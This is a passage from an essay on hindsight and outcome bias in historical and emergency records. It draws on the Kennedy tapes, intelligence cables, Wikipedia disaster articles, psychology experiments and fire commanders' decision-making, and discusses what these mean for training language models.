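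One item on Stern's list looks more like an effect of hindsight. Robert Kennedy wrote that Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had made "uncannily accurate" predictions of Soviet behaviour. Stern found Thompson's advice on the tapes erratic and contradictory, and Thompson was among the most persistent opponents of the trade the president made. Robert had little obvious reason to exaggerate the accuracy of someone else's forecasts, but after the Soviets backed down, he may have more easily remembered the predictions that had come true.

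The two causes also work together. The peaceful ending made it flattering to have been a dove. If the crisis had ended in a successful invasion, Robert might have quoted the same tape to prove that he had wanted to invade all along. The story also changed quickly. Michael Dobbs, a journalist who wrote a history of the crisis, describes a magazine article from its immediate aftermath that already cast Robert as the leading dove. The article drew on an off-the-record interview with the president.

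Historians still disagree about Robert Kennedy's position, even with the tapes. Stern considers him hawkish throughout. Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, agrees that he pressed for an invasion at first, but describes him as shifting between camps as signals came from his brother and from Moscow. Dobbs also finds a "kernel of truth" in the Trollope ploy, because Robert did help rewrite the reply to focus on Khrushchev's gentler letter. In Dobbs's view, the story is most wrong about the mood of the meeting, where exhausted men stumbled towards a compromise that later looked like a clever plan.

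People and AI systems that learn from the tapes will probably read a transcript, which introduces its own errors. Stern (2000) checked the first complete published edition of the 22 hours then available and found mistakes throughout. Kennedy had called nuclear war "the final failure", but the transcript has "the prime failure". General Maxwell Taylor warned that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles would soon be ready to fire, but the transcript has him saying they already were. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, Kennedy's "conversation" with the Soviets about Cuba became "compensation". These errors remained even though the editors had hired court reporters, cleaned up the sound and replayed difficult passages a dozen times or more. A later printing corrected three of the errors Stern had found, without marking the changes. A language model trained on the first edition would have learned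 that Taylor was certain the missiles were ready, when he was actually unsure.

### Hindsight without a reputation to protect

Hindsight can also distort accounts by historians who took no part in the events and so have less self-interest than participants. In *Bound to Happen*, Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2019) argue that historians routinely understate how uncertain the past was to the people living through it, and so become too confident in their explanations. They call this explanation bias. In one of their examples, the historian Eric Hobsbawm describes Theodore Roosevelt as the head of a ruling elite that took the United States into war with Spain in 1898. Roosevelt was then assistant secretary of the navy, an important post but well below the cabinet. He became president three years later, and Mukharji and Zeckhauser suspect that his fame as president led Hobsbawm to overstate his earlier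 role.

They also counted words in three American newspapers in the 30 days before and the 30 days after the 2016 presidential election, which Donald Trump unexpectedly won. Articles mentioning "working-class men", a group that commentators associated with Trump, rose from 97 to 182. Articles mentioning "suburban women", whom commentators expected to favour Hillary Clinton, fell from 87 to 50. "Populism" rose from 259 to 595. The voters had not changed much in a month, and a small number of votes in a few states decided the election.

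Some of the shift was reasonable, because exit polls and results gave reporters new information about who had voted for whom. The search also counted any article containing the right words, even if it was not explaining the result, and Mukharji and Zeckhauser did not read the roughly two thousand articles to check. Still, the same newspapers were writing about the same electorate before and after a known date, so the comparison is cleaner than most memoirs allow. It suggests that hindsight changes which facts writers think are worth mentioning, even when those facts are all true.

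### Were the warnings really there?

That kind of selection matters most when people look back for warnings. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) examined why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the US government, which could read Japan's top-secret codes and usually predicted its diplomatic moves. She concluded that signals, meaning real clues to the attack, had reached Washington and the commanders in the Pacific, but were mixed in with far more irrelevant or misleading messages, which she called noise. Nobody knew which messages were signals until after the attack, when anyone could pick them out.

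The economist Thomas Schelling added other reasons in his foreword, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces in part. People put things off, disagree, or assume somebody else is dealing with the problem, and they are slow to act until they are sure the moment has come. Films use music to signal that moment to the audience, Schelling noted, but "real life provides no musical background". A history that goes from one ignored signal to the next gives its readers a similar cue. Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, remarked that after less than three years the atmosphere of autumn 1962 was already almost as hard to recall as that of 1941.

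Wohlstetter's idea became what the political scientist James Wirtz called the "First Law of Intelligence Failure", which holds that warning signs are always present before a surprise. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested it on State Department cables about the fall of the Shah of Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, two events of 1979 that many people regard as failures of American intelligence. They also searched cables from the quiet years between 1973 and the mid-1970s, when no such disaster followed.

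The researchers collected 45,385 cables on Iran and 15,684 on Afghanistan, then removed duplicates and damaged texts. A language-processing model turned each cable into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Within successive 90-day periods, a program picked out cables that lay far from all the others as candidate signals. Because the number of outliers depends heavily on the program's settings, the researchers tried nine combinations and kept the cables that stood out in at least three. They also averaged the cables in each 30-day period and looked for abrupt changes in the average or the spread, as a rough substitute for "connecting the dots" between messages.

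Unusual cables were slightly more common in the first half of the period and did not become more frequent before the crises. Some look like warnings now, such as a 1978 report that Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the opposition, was getting arms from Libya. But unusual cables from 1973 and 1976 described student protests and labour unrest in Iran that came to nothing, and others from 1974 and 1975 described instability in Afghanistan, but no collapse soon followed. Abrupt changes in the overall pattern became more frequent towards 1979, though they were not much larger than earlier ones. An analyst reading the cables as they arrived would have seen a fairly steady flow of ambiguous news.

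Kern and colleagues acknowledge that their method is crude. It looks for unusual cables, so it can flag ones that are not warnings and miss real warnings that look routine. One of the strongest outliers concerned Afghan apricots. The cables also exclude the secret intelligence that analysts would have read alongside them. Kern and colleagues report their result somewhat inconsistently, describing the proportion of unusual cables as roughly constant in one place and as lower before the failures in another. Classifying the quiet years as a "success" also depends on hindsight.

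Even so, the finding is a bigger problem for the First Law than for Wohlstetter. She had said that signals existed among the noise in one case, and Kern and colleagues found that the noise in quiet years contains messages that look just as alarming. Their evidence strengthens her main point, although they accuse her of paying only "lip service" to the danger of hindsight.

An earlier analysis of the Iranian cables put more weight on how people wrote and read them. In *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution*, Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021) studied the volume and tone of the cables. They found that American officials in Iran had reported the protests but did not stress how serious they were until too late, while officials in Washington were busy with other events. The ambassador sent "Thinking the Unthinkable", his cable raising the possibility of the Shah's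 fall, on 9 November 1978, about ten weeks before the Shah left the country. Senior officials' memoirs give a simpler account that is convenient for the people who made the policy. According to *Policy Perception and Misperception*, these memoirs largely take it for granted that the CIA failed, and many people concluded that better intelligence might have saved the monarchy.

It was also unclear when the emergency had ended. According to the National Security Archive, American officials tended to believe for months after the Shah's departure that they could come to terms with the new government or that it would soon collapse. A cable from that spring was therefore written with hindsight about the Shah's fall, but while the outcome of everything else was still unknown.

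For an AI system, the messages from quiet years such as 1973 and 1976 may be the most valuable part of such an archive. Few authors have reason to quote them, and books about the revolution quote the cables that seem to foretell it. A model trained mainly on those books would see upheaval follow protests and strange reports nearly every time, and might learn to warn of it far too readily. It would need the messages from the quiet years to learn how often no upheaval follows such reports.

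### What careful historians can recover

Live records are not necessarily a better guide to the past than history books. The people on the Kennedy tapes were wrong on several important points, and no one could discover this from the tapes alone. Dobbs compared the tapes with naval records, raw intelligence film and interviews with Soviet veterans, and listed what the president did not know.

| What Kennedy and his advisers believed | What later evidence showed |
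|---|---|
| 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians were in Cuba | 43,000 Soviet troops were there, many of them heavily armed |
| American ships were about to intercept Soviet missile carriers on 24 October | Khrushchev had turned those ships back more than a day earlier, and they were over 500 miles away |
| Anti-aircraft fire had hit a navy reconnaissance plane on 27 October | The navy planes were undamaged |

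Kennedy also did not know that Soviet forces on the island held 98 tactical nuclear warheads, short-range weapons that could have destroyed an American landing force. Rusk's remark that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" until the other fellow blinked described a confrontation at sea that never happened. Participants believed it had happened and repeated the story in memoirs, until historians with access to both countries' archives corrected it.

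A good history can therefore give a reader more of the decision context than the live record does. Dobbs reports what Kennedy believed, when he believed it and how far it was from the truth. He does the same for the CIA analysts who dismissed an accurate report from an informant at a Cuban port. The informant had seen rockets more than 20 metres long coming off a Soviet ship in September. But an official estimate issued the same day concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and junior analysts were reluctant to contradict it. This context makes their mistake understandable. To judge how serious it was, a reader would also want to know how many similar reports had turned out to be false.

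Mukharji and Zeckhauser describe the same ideal. They write that good historians make clear what decision makers knew and did not know, what futures they imagined, and how uncertainty affected their decisions. Good historians also compare rival explanations. Doing this for every claim would be exhausting, and Mukharji and Zeckhauser point out that academics get little reward for it, because a confident story reads better than a careful one. The practice exists, but Mukharji and Zeckhauser do not say how common it is.

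This is probably the best reply to the claim that models inherit the distortions of hindsight. A developer could give more weight to books that reconstruct events day by day than to other retrospective accounts. Unlike raw records, such books would also teach a model which confident statements made during a crisis were false. But they are hard to produce. Dobbs estimated in 2008 that less than half of the American records on the missile crisis were public, and few floods or hospital emergencies attract a historian willing to spend years on them.

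### Guessing what is in a closed archive

A model that cannot read the missing records may be able to work out roughly what they contain, as historians often do. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) call this retrodiction and argue that historians should state their guesses openly and check them when new documents appear.

They suggest four ways to do this. An author can end an article with specific predictions about unreleased files and state a confidence level for each. A researcher can publish predictions before visiting an archive. Anyone can search older books for guesses that later releases have confirmed or refuted. The most ambitious option is a tournament, in which organisers choose recently released documents that the participants have not seen, describe the background, and score the participants' predictions of their contents.

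In his biography, Schlesinger in effect inferred Robert Kennedy's position in closed meetings from the papers he was allowed to see, and the tapes later proved him wrong. Gill and colleagues give another example. At least one historian had concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States ceased to be an issue in 1940, but later archival finds showed that the debts caused diplomatic friction for decades afterward. Gill and colleagues expect many retrodictions to fail, because studies of forecasting have found most experts' predictions to be fairly inaccurate. They have not yet run a tournament, so they cannot say how well historians would do.

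They propose all this for human scholars, but a tournament would suit language models too. Organisers could use files released after a model's training data ends, so that it could not have read the answers, and ask it what the advisers decided, what they doubted, which options they rejected and what they wrongly believed. Good results would weaken the case that training on retrospective accounts leaves a model ignorant of how people decide, while a model that could guess the decisions but not the doubts would strengthen it.

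A good result would still cover only the records that governments eventually release, and some omissions leave a reader with no evidence to reason from. On the worst day of the missile crisis, an American spy plane on a routine mission to the North Pole strayed over the Soviet Union, and Soviet fighters took off to shoot it down. The official Air Force history of the pilot's unit calls the mission "100 percent successful" and does not mention the detour. Dobbs spent three years asking the Air Force for its records of the flight and received nothing.

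## Experiments on people who write and read with the outcome known

Psychologists can isolate the effect of hindsight by giving everyone in an experiment the same facts and varying only what they are told about the outcome. A historian comparing a memoir with a tape of the same events cannot easily tell whether hindsight, vanity or poor memory caused the differences.

Baruch Fischhoff, an American psychologist, published the first experiments of this kind in 1975. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read no ending, and four other groups each read a final sentence giving a different outcome. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the text. The figures below come from a German chapter by von der Beck, Oeberst and colleagues, *Hätte die Geschichte auch anders verlaufen können?* ("Could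 history have gone differently?").

| Outcome | Estimate by people who did not know the ending | Estimate by people told that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace treaty | 32.3% | 48% |
| Stalemate, peace treaty | 12.3% | 27% |

One sentence raised the estimates by about 18 percentage points on average and changed how relevant people thought the other facts were, although those facts were the same for everyone.

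Fischhoff then asked new participants to answer as if they did not know the ending, or as they thought someone without that knowledge would. They still overestimated the likelihood of the outcome they had read about, and seemed unaware that knowing it had affected them. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the danger of this bias as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". People who think they could have predicted the last crisis may be too confident about the next one.

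But instructions can sometimes reduce hindsight bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which people who knew an outcome first gave it an average probability of 58.9 per cent. When the researchers then asked for a foresight judgment, the average fell to 49.2 per cent, a correction about as large as the usual bias. Some of what psychologists measure as hindsight bias may therefore depend on how people understand the question.

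The typical effect is also smaller than in the Gurkha experiment. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, equal to a correlation of 0.17. The doctoral dissertation *I knew it all along* (Von der Beck, 2018) cites a later meta-analysis that found a difference of 0.33 standard deviations for real events, which is about the same size. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, roughly 63 per cent of those who know an outcome would rate it as more likely than the average person who does not know it. The effect is modest for any one person, but a training corpus contains the work of many authors, and a bias they share will not average out.

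In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the classic study of outcome bias, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge decisions by doctors and gamblers. In one case, a surgeon recommended a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. Some students read that the operation succeeded and others that the patient died. The risk and the reasons for operating were the same, but students rated the decision more highly when the patient lived. When asked, most students said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

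### Why explanations matter

Hindsight bias has at least three parts, which do not always occur together. People may misremember what they expected, feel that an event was inevitable, or feel that they could have foreseen it. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning the outcomes, but remembered their earlier expectations as closer to those outcomes than they had been.

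Von der Beck uses causal model theory to explain when hindsight bias appears. After an event, people look for its causes. They notice facts that fit what happened and give them more weight, while facts that pointed to another outcome seem irrelevant. The resulting explanation makes the event look more likely than it was. If people cannot find an explanation, or the event seems to be pure chance, they generally show no hindsight bias. A very surprising event can produce the reverse of the bias.

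This theory gives a reason to expect more hindsight bias in writing about disasters than about other events. Disasters are usually unexpected and harmful, so people badly want to know why they happened, and most start looking for causes only afterwards.

### Wikipedia before and after

Wikipedia is useful for testing this because it keeps every version of every article, so anyone can see what the page on a nuclear power station contained the day before an accident. Wikipedia also has rules against bias, which require editors to use reliable sources and keep a neutral point of view.

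In an early study of 17 events, von der Beck and colleagues compared three versions of each German Wikipedia article: the last one before the event, the first one after it, and the one eight weeks later. Two people rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each version suggested that the event would happen. The average was clearly higher for the eight-week versions, although 6 of the 17 articles showed no difference.

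The article on the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station showed how this happened. Before the March 2011 disaster, it had two main sections, one on accidents and one on the reactors' technical data. Eight weeks after it, the article had new sections on the risks of the reactor type, design flaws, poor protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, and incidents that the operator had covered up. Much of this information had been public before the disaster, but nobody had put it in the article.

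Those facts were already available when the earlier article was written, unlike the hidden burst tank on Apollo 13, but editors had not thought them worth including. Adding them afterwards was reasonable, and the later article better explains why the plant failed. But it gives a misleading picture of how the plant looked to an ordinary reader in early 2011.

The team then ran a larger study, led by Aileen Oeberst and reprinted in von der Beck's dissertation. They chose 33 events of six kinds: elections, official decisions, personal decisions, disasters, sports results and scientific discoveries. They used three versions of the article on each event, or 99 texts in all. Ten coders who did not know the study's purpose rated each text on the same five-point scale. They had to rate the earliest version of an article before seeing the later ones. Half the events were unfamiliar to the coders,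 but familiarity made no difference to the results, so the coders' own hindsight probably did not cause them.

The ratings rose significantly for disasters but not for the other five kinds of event. The eight-week versions suggested the disaster significantly more strongly than either of the earlier versions, and the first versions after the disaster did not differ from those before it. This fits causal model theory, because the first edits after a disaster often report only that it has happened, and editors add explanations later.

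The disaster result rests on only six articles. The other categories were just as small, so the study could easily have missed a modest bias in them. A second measure was a computer count of words connected with causes, certainty, insight and similar ideas. Across all kinds of event, their share rose slightly, from 3.15 per cent before the events to 3.49 per cent eight weeks afterwards. But the count included tentative words such as "maybe", which hardly suggest that an event was inevitable.

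The bias was mostly in the choice of facts, each of which could be true, well sourced and neutrally worded. Explicit claims that an event had been predictable were rare in every version and did not increase. A developer therefore could not remove hindsight from a training corpus by searching for phrases like "it was no surprise that".

Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2020), in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, compared hindsight bias in people and in Wikipedia for the same state election. They questioned some participants before and after the result, and asked others to rate versions of the Wikipedia article from the same two times. The people showed hindsight bias, but the researchers found substantial statistical evidence that the article had none, which is a stronger result than failing to find any.

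Hindsight may not bias everything people write about the past. For elections and probably many other subjects, Wikipedia's rules or its many editors seem to keep the bias out, but disasters are the exception. A model might therefore learn a fair picture of politics from Wikipedia and a distorted one of industrial accidents, and its developers would not notice by checking articles at random.

### The dam that collapsed

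The same researchers had 176 people write new Wikipedia articles, because old ones cannot show what their authors believed. Everyone received 11 invented newspaper articles about a dam in the Spanish Pyrenees, including one that described its modern construction and another that reported protests over its safety. Half the participants also learned that the dam had collapsed in 1993 and flooded nearby villages. The researchers explained Wikipedia's rules and gave everyone 35 to 40 minutes to write an article, alone or in a group of three.

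Participants who knew about the collapse put its probability at 21.7 per cent on average, even though the researchers had asked them to ignore what they knew. Those who did not know put it at 7.1 per cent. Three raters then read the articles without being told who had written them, and scored how strongly each one suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable. Articles by people who knew averaged 2.49 out of 5, compared with 1.92 for the others. Participants who thought the collapse more likely tended to write articles that scored higher.

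Writing in groups made no difference to the bias. Three people who all know the ending will probably find the same facts important, so they are unlikely to correct one another. The participants mostly kept to neutral language and often cited their sources, but the bias remained. The experiment had no group that wrote without Wikipedia's rules, so it cannot show whether the rules reduced the bias.

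This is the most direct evidence so far for the argument's third premise, that hindsight changes what people write. All the authors had the same 11 articles, and none had a reputation to protect. But some authors presumably mentioned the collapse, so the raters could have guessed which group had written those articles. An article may also seem to suggest a disaster simply because it reports the collapse. A stricter test would remove every mention of the collapse before showing the articles to raters.

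Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2023) later examined the conditions under which hindsight bias enters writing in *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*, using one field study and three experiments, all in the context of Wikipedia. The dam experiment had used only a disaster, so it could not show whether people would write about a surprising football result in the same way.

### What readers take from these articles

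The researchers also tested whether a biased article affects its readers. They recruited 135 people who had never heard of the 2009 accident at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric power station in Siberia, which killed 75 people. One group read general information about the station. A second group also read a short notice about the accident and its cause. A third group read the Wikipedia article from eight weeks after the accident, which coders had rated as strongly suggestive of the accident.

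| Average rating | General information only | With a notice of the accident | Wikipedia article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the accident | 17.5% | 18.5% | 25.8% |
| Inevitability (1 to 5) | 2.36 | 2.82 | 3.27 |
| Foreseeability (1 to 5) | 1.96 | 2.08 | 2.32 |

The notice barely changed how likely the accident seemed, but it made the accident seem more inevitable. The article made it seem even more inevitable. The further increases in perceived likelihood and foreseeability between the second and third groups were not statistically significant, meaning chance could fairly easily have produced them.

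Readers of the article also learned more about the station, so part of the change may have been reasonable. A related experiment partly addressed this by using an event people already knew about. Von der Beck had 446 people in six countries read the Fukushima article as it stood either before the disaster or eight weeks after it. Those who read the later version rated the disaster about 1.2 points more likely on an 11-point scale. They also rated it more foreseeable, but not more inevitable. In a follow-up with 144 people, the later article raised Americans' ratings but had no clear effect on Vietnamese participants, who read it in translation.

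So hindsight can pass from an author to a text and from the text to some readers. The argument's fourth premise is that something similar happens when a language model reads the text. These experiments cannot settle that, because a model can read thousands of other documents about the same subject, including some from before the event. Other researchers have looked directly for hindsight and outcome bias in language models.

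### Hindsight without an ending

On 8 March 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people aboard. Just over a week later, von der Beck and her colleagues asked 432 people, recruited through German universities, to divide 100 per cent among four possible explanations according to how likely they thought each was: a hijacking followed by a crash, a hijacking followed by a safe landing, a technical failure, and deliberate damage such as a terrorist attack.

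A year later searchers had still not found the aircraft, and nobody knew what had happened on board. The researchers contacted the participants again, and 100 answered. The researchers asked 42 to give their current opinion and the other 58 to repeat, as accurately as possible, what they had said the year before.

| Explanation | Current-opinion group: 2014 | Current-opinion group: 2015 | Recall group: actual answer in 2014 | Recall group: answer as remembered in 2015 |
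|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked, then crashed | 29.4% | 15.2% | 32.5% | 23.0% |
| Hijacked, then landed | 35.5% | 11.3% | 27.2% | 12.4% |
| Technical failure | 20.0% | 50.2% | 21.0% | 41.3% |

Opinion had shifted from hijacking towards technical failure. People in the recall group had given technical failure 21 per cent in 2014, but remembered giving it about twice as much. Their memories did not differ significantly from the other group's current opinions. Simple forgetting explains this poorly, because people who had forgotten their answers and spread their guesses evenly would have given each explanation about 25 per cent.

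Fewer than a quarter of the original participants came back, and they may have been unusually interested in the case. The researchers also had to infer what the recall group now believed from what the other group said. They addressed both problems in a laboratory study, in which 94 people read about an invented ferry that had gone missing in the Philippines. The first text pointed to a technical fault. About four days later, some participants read that overloading was the most likely cause, while others read that searchers had found the wreck and confirmed that overloading was the cause.

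People who had read only that overloading was the likely explanation recalled their first estimates for it as 42 per cent on average, when they had actually been 26 per cent. Those who had read that it was confirmed recalled 46 per cent instead of 31 per cent. The likely explanation therefore distorted memory about as much as the confirmed one. But people partly corrected for what they had since learned, because their current estimates were much higher, at about 76 per cent across the whole study.

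This complicates the distinction between live records and retrospective accounts. A situation report from the third week of an epidemic is a live record, but it may misstate what the responders believed in the first week if they have since changed their minds about how the disease spreads. Intra-action reviews, which countries hold in the middle of an emergency, have the same weakness.

Log entries and recordings made at the time largely avoid this problem. Liebergot's suspicion of the sensors is on tape with a timestamp, so nothing Houston learned later could change it. For anyone choosing training material, the date someone recorded a belief may matter as much as whether the crisis was over.

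### Newspapers and official reports

Von der Beck expects journalism to show at least as much hindsight bias as Wikipedia, but did not test this. Journalists have to explain an event briefly, often on the day it happens, and their rules on neutrality may be less strict than Wikipedia's. The newspaper counts by Mukharji and Zeckhauser offer some support. They show that coverage changed sharply after the 2016 American election, whereas Oeberst's team found no bias in Wikipedia's article on an election. But the two studies measured different things, and a newspaper can start writing about working-class men without suggesting that their votes made the result inevitable.

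Official accident reports have more in common with Wikipedia's disaster articles. Investigators usually start work because something went wrong, and they have to explain it. They may also have to decide who was at fault. Von der Beck and colleagues cite research in which people judged the same conduct as more negligent when it had led to harm. All this would make hindsight bias more likely.

Investigators have months or years, while the people writing about the dam had 40 minutes. They can read the logs and question witnesses about what they knew at each point. A report that sets out this evidence in order could give readers more of the decision context than an encyclopedia article. This may not make investigators' conclusions less biased, since Fischhoff's participants also had all the relevant facts in front of them.

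After-action reports may be less affected by hindsight bias because many of them hardly discuss causes, as Savoia and colleagues found. Causal model theory predicts little hindsight bias where there is little explanation.

The Wikipedia method could be adapted to test official reports. Researchers could compare a regulator's inspection reports on a factory from before an accident with the accident report's description of the same factory. After removing any mention of the accident, they could have coders rate how dangerous each text makes the factory seem. The researchers would also need inspection reports on similar factories that never had an accident, to see how often the same warnings appeared and no accident followed.

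## Recordings of emergency commanders at work

An AI system can learn from live records how people make decisions only if the decision process leaves some trace in the records. When psychologists filmed fire officers commanding real emergencies, much of the planning that official guidance calls for did not appear in what the officers said or did.

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) studied incident commanders in the UK fire service, who direct the work at the scene. The commanders wore helmet cameras at 33 incidents, from minor ones with little threat to life to major road accidents. Official guidance at the time said that a commander gathers information, considers alternative courses of action, forms a plan and then carries it out. To test whether commanders followed this sequence, the researchers sorted everything in the footage into three activities.

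| Activity | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation assessment | Taking in information about the scene, the hazards and the crews | "There's smoke issuing" |
| Plan formulation | Naming a problem, setting goals, putting tasks in order | "We need to stop fire spread" |
| Plan execution | Giving orders and controlling the work | Sending a team to search the first floor with a hose reel |

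They then looked at which activity followed which, ignoring immediate repeats. The main measure was the share of moves out of assessment that led straight to action:

p = (assessment → execution) / [(assessment → execution) + (assessment → planning)]

The score, p, would be 0 for a commander who always followed the guidance and 1 for one who never planned after assessing the situation. Cohen-Hatton and Honey's summary of the result, in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, is that commanders were significantly more likely to go from assessment straight to action than to planning, so p was above one half. This was true from the start of the incidents, when one would expect the most planning.

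The commanders may have acted without a plan because a familiar problem brought a familiar response to mind, or they may have planned silently. The footage doesn't show which. The difference hardly matters for a language model, because either way a transcript would contain a remark about smoke followed by an order about a hose, with no reason in between. The transcript would also leave out much of what the commander saw, since people seldom describe aloud what everyone around them can see.

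### Training commanders to say what they expect

Cohen-Hatton and Honey next tried to make commanders' planning explicit. They gave one group of experienced commanders about an hour of standard training. Another group spent the hour learning to ask three questions before acting: why am I doing this, what do I expect to happen, and are the benefits worth the risks? Both groups then commanded simulated emergencies, in which actors or computer-generated characters delivered scripted news, such as a distraught parent's report that a child was trapped inside.

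The first experiment used virtual reality, and the second used a training ground with real crews and fire engines. Both included a house fire, a road accident and a fire in a skip that spread to a shop. For the third experiment, the researchers set fire to a disused building.

| | Virtual reality | Training ground | Burning building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | 46 | 10 | 24 |
| Usual step after assessment, standard training | Action | Action | Action |
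| Usual step after assessment, three questions | Planning | No clear preference | No clear preference |
| Difference between groups, in standard deviations | 1.62 | 2.82 | 1.87 |
| Times a commander looked ahead, standard / three questions | 4.95 / 11.79 | 3.20 / 4.80 | 0.92 / 4.92 |
| Seconds to respond to a surprise, standard / three questions | 5.73 / 4.45 | 2.59 / 1.76 | 1.50 / 2.67 |

These effects are large for an hour's training, given that most of the commanders had been in command for years. The increase in looking ahead was statistically significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second, which had only ten commanders. None of the differences in response time was significant, but in the burning building the commanders who had learned the questions took about a second longer on average, and 24 people are too few to rule out a small delay.

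Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge that they do not know whether anyone made better decisions. The second group had also just spent an hour answering the three questions aloud, so part of the result may simply show that they had learned to voice plans they would otherwise have kept to themselves. That would still help their crews, and it would put more of the decision context on tape for anyone who wanted to learn from the recordings.

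The findings also changed the official text. According to Cardiff University's *Improving decision-making in the emergency services*, the three questions are now part of national guidance for UK fire services and of the joint doctrine for all the emergency services. The National Fire Chiefs Council now tells commanders that the first officer to reach a life-threatening incident is likely to decide intuitively. Its guidance includes a rapid mental check before acting. A model trained on this guidance would learn a more realistic picture of command than one trained on the earlier manual, even though the guidance is not a live record.

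The Cardiff researchers found a similar habit in the committees of senior officials that coordinate the response to major incidents in Britain. They analysed footage of these committees recorded at exercises in Wales in 2015 and 2016 and at a large exercise in London. The committees did little to identify alternatives or look ahead, although national guidance called for both.

### Recognition-primed decisions

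The American psychologist Gary Klein had described the same jump from looking to acting in the 1980s, without cameras. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers wanted to know how the officers chose between options and expected to hear about difficult choices, but the officers hardly ever thought they had made a choice.

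The researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when at least two courses of action had been possible. Sometimes the researchers had to suggest the second option because the officer could not think of one. At 127 of these points, the officer had recognised a familiar type of situation and taken the usual action for it. At 11, the officer had to invent something. Officers had deliberately compared options at only 18, or fewer than 12 per cent. Officers estimated that they made 132 of the 156 decisions in less than a minute each.

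Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. A commander matches the scene to a type learned from experience, and so has an idea of what is achievable, which signs to watch, what should happen next, and what to do first. Klein and MacGregor (1988) distinguish three versions in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*. In the simplest, the commander carries out the first action that comes to mind. In the second, the commander has a little more time and first imagines carrying out the action to check for problems. In the third, the imagined action fails, so the commander changes it or moves on to the next most typical action, and tests that in the same way. The commander does not compare the merits of several options in any of the three.

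One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a motorway bridge and was hanging face down over the supports of a road sign. The officer first considered the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and turning the woman over would have endangered her and the crew. A strap, the second standard device, had the same drawback. The officer then tried to think of a new way to use the strap, but every idea was too complicated to explain to the crew. The fourth option was the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be put on from behind. The officer went through all these options in less than a minute. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that a plain rope around her wrists would have worked better.

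A log of this rescue would probably include the belt and perhaps the fall, and reviewers might well recommend the rope afterward. Neither the log nor the review would include the three rejected ideas or the reasons for rejecting them, which are most of what a learner would need to handle a different rescue.

Deciding by recognition suits fast emergencies and people who have seen many like them. Three of Klein's 32 incidents were stages of one oil pumping station fire that took a week to contain and was beyond the local crews' experience. Officers at that fire compared options or invented new ones at 12 of 22 decision points, nearly always in a group. An epidemic or a long power failure may resemble the pumping station fire more than a house fire. People in such emergencies have time to talk and write about alternatives, so their live records should contain more of their reasoning.

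### Cues that experts do not mention

In another of Klein's cases, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire, at the back. The water had little effect. The officer backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and quiet. The officer had no idea what was wrong but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement, beneath them.

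The officer attributed the decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues instead explained it by the fire's heat, noise and response to water, which did not fit together as they would in an ordinary house fire. They could offer this explanation only because the interview had prompted the officer to describe the heat and the quiet.

They developed a procedure for this, which they later named the critical decision method. The interviewer picks an unusual incident in which experience made a difference and lets the expert tell the whole story without interruption. The two then go back over it and build a timeline, often with a map. At each point where the expert's understanding changed, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what the goal was, what the expert expected next and what else might have been possible. Asking what change the expert expected can make vague advice specific.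 For example, a commander who says you must know whether water is reaching the fire can explain that the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds, and that if it does not, the fire is probably somewhere else.

Medical teaching has had similar gaps. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, Miletello (1995) examined how nurses in newborn intensive care notice the start of NEC, a dangerous bowel disease. Each early sign is slight and likely to appear at some point in any baby's stay, so experienced nurses follow several signs over time and watch for clusters. Miletello found that the nursing literature of the day did little to teach this.

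Some cues may be impossible to put into words. Officers at a fire in a plastics factory judged that the roof was dangerous to stand on because it felt "spongy". Every roof feels a little spongy to a beginner, and Klein and colleagues concluded that people can learn the difference only by walking on both safe and dangerous roofs. More text would not give a language model that skill, although an agent with suitable sensors might learn it by practice.

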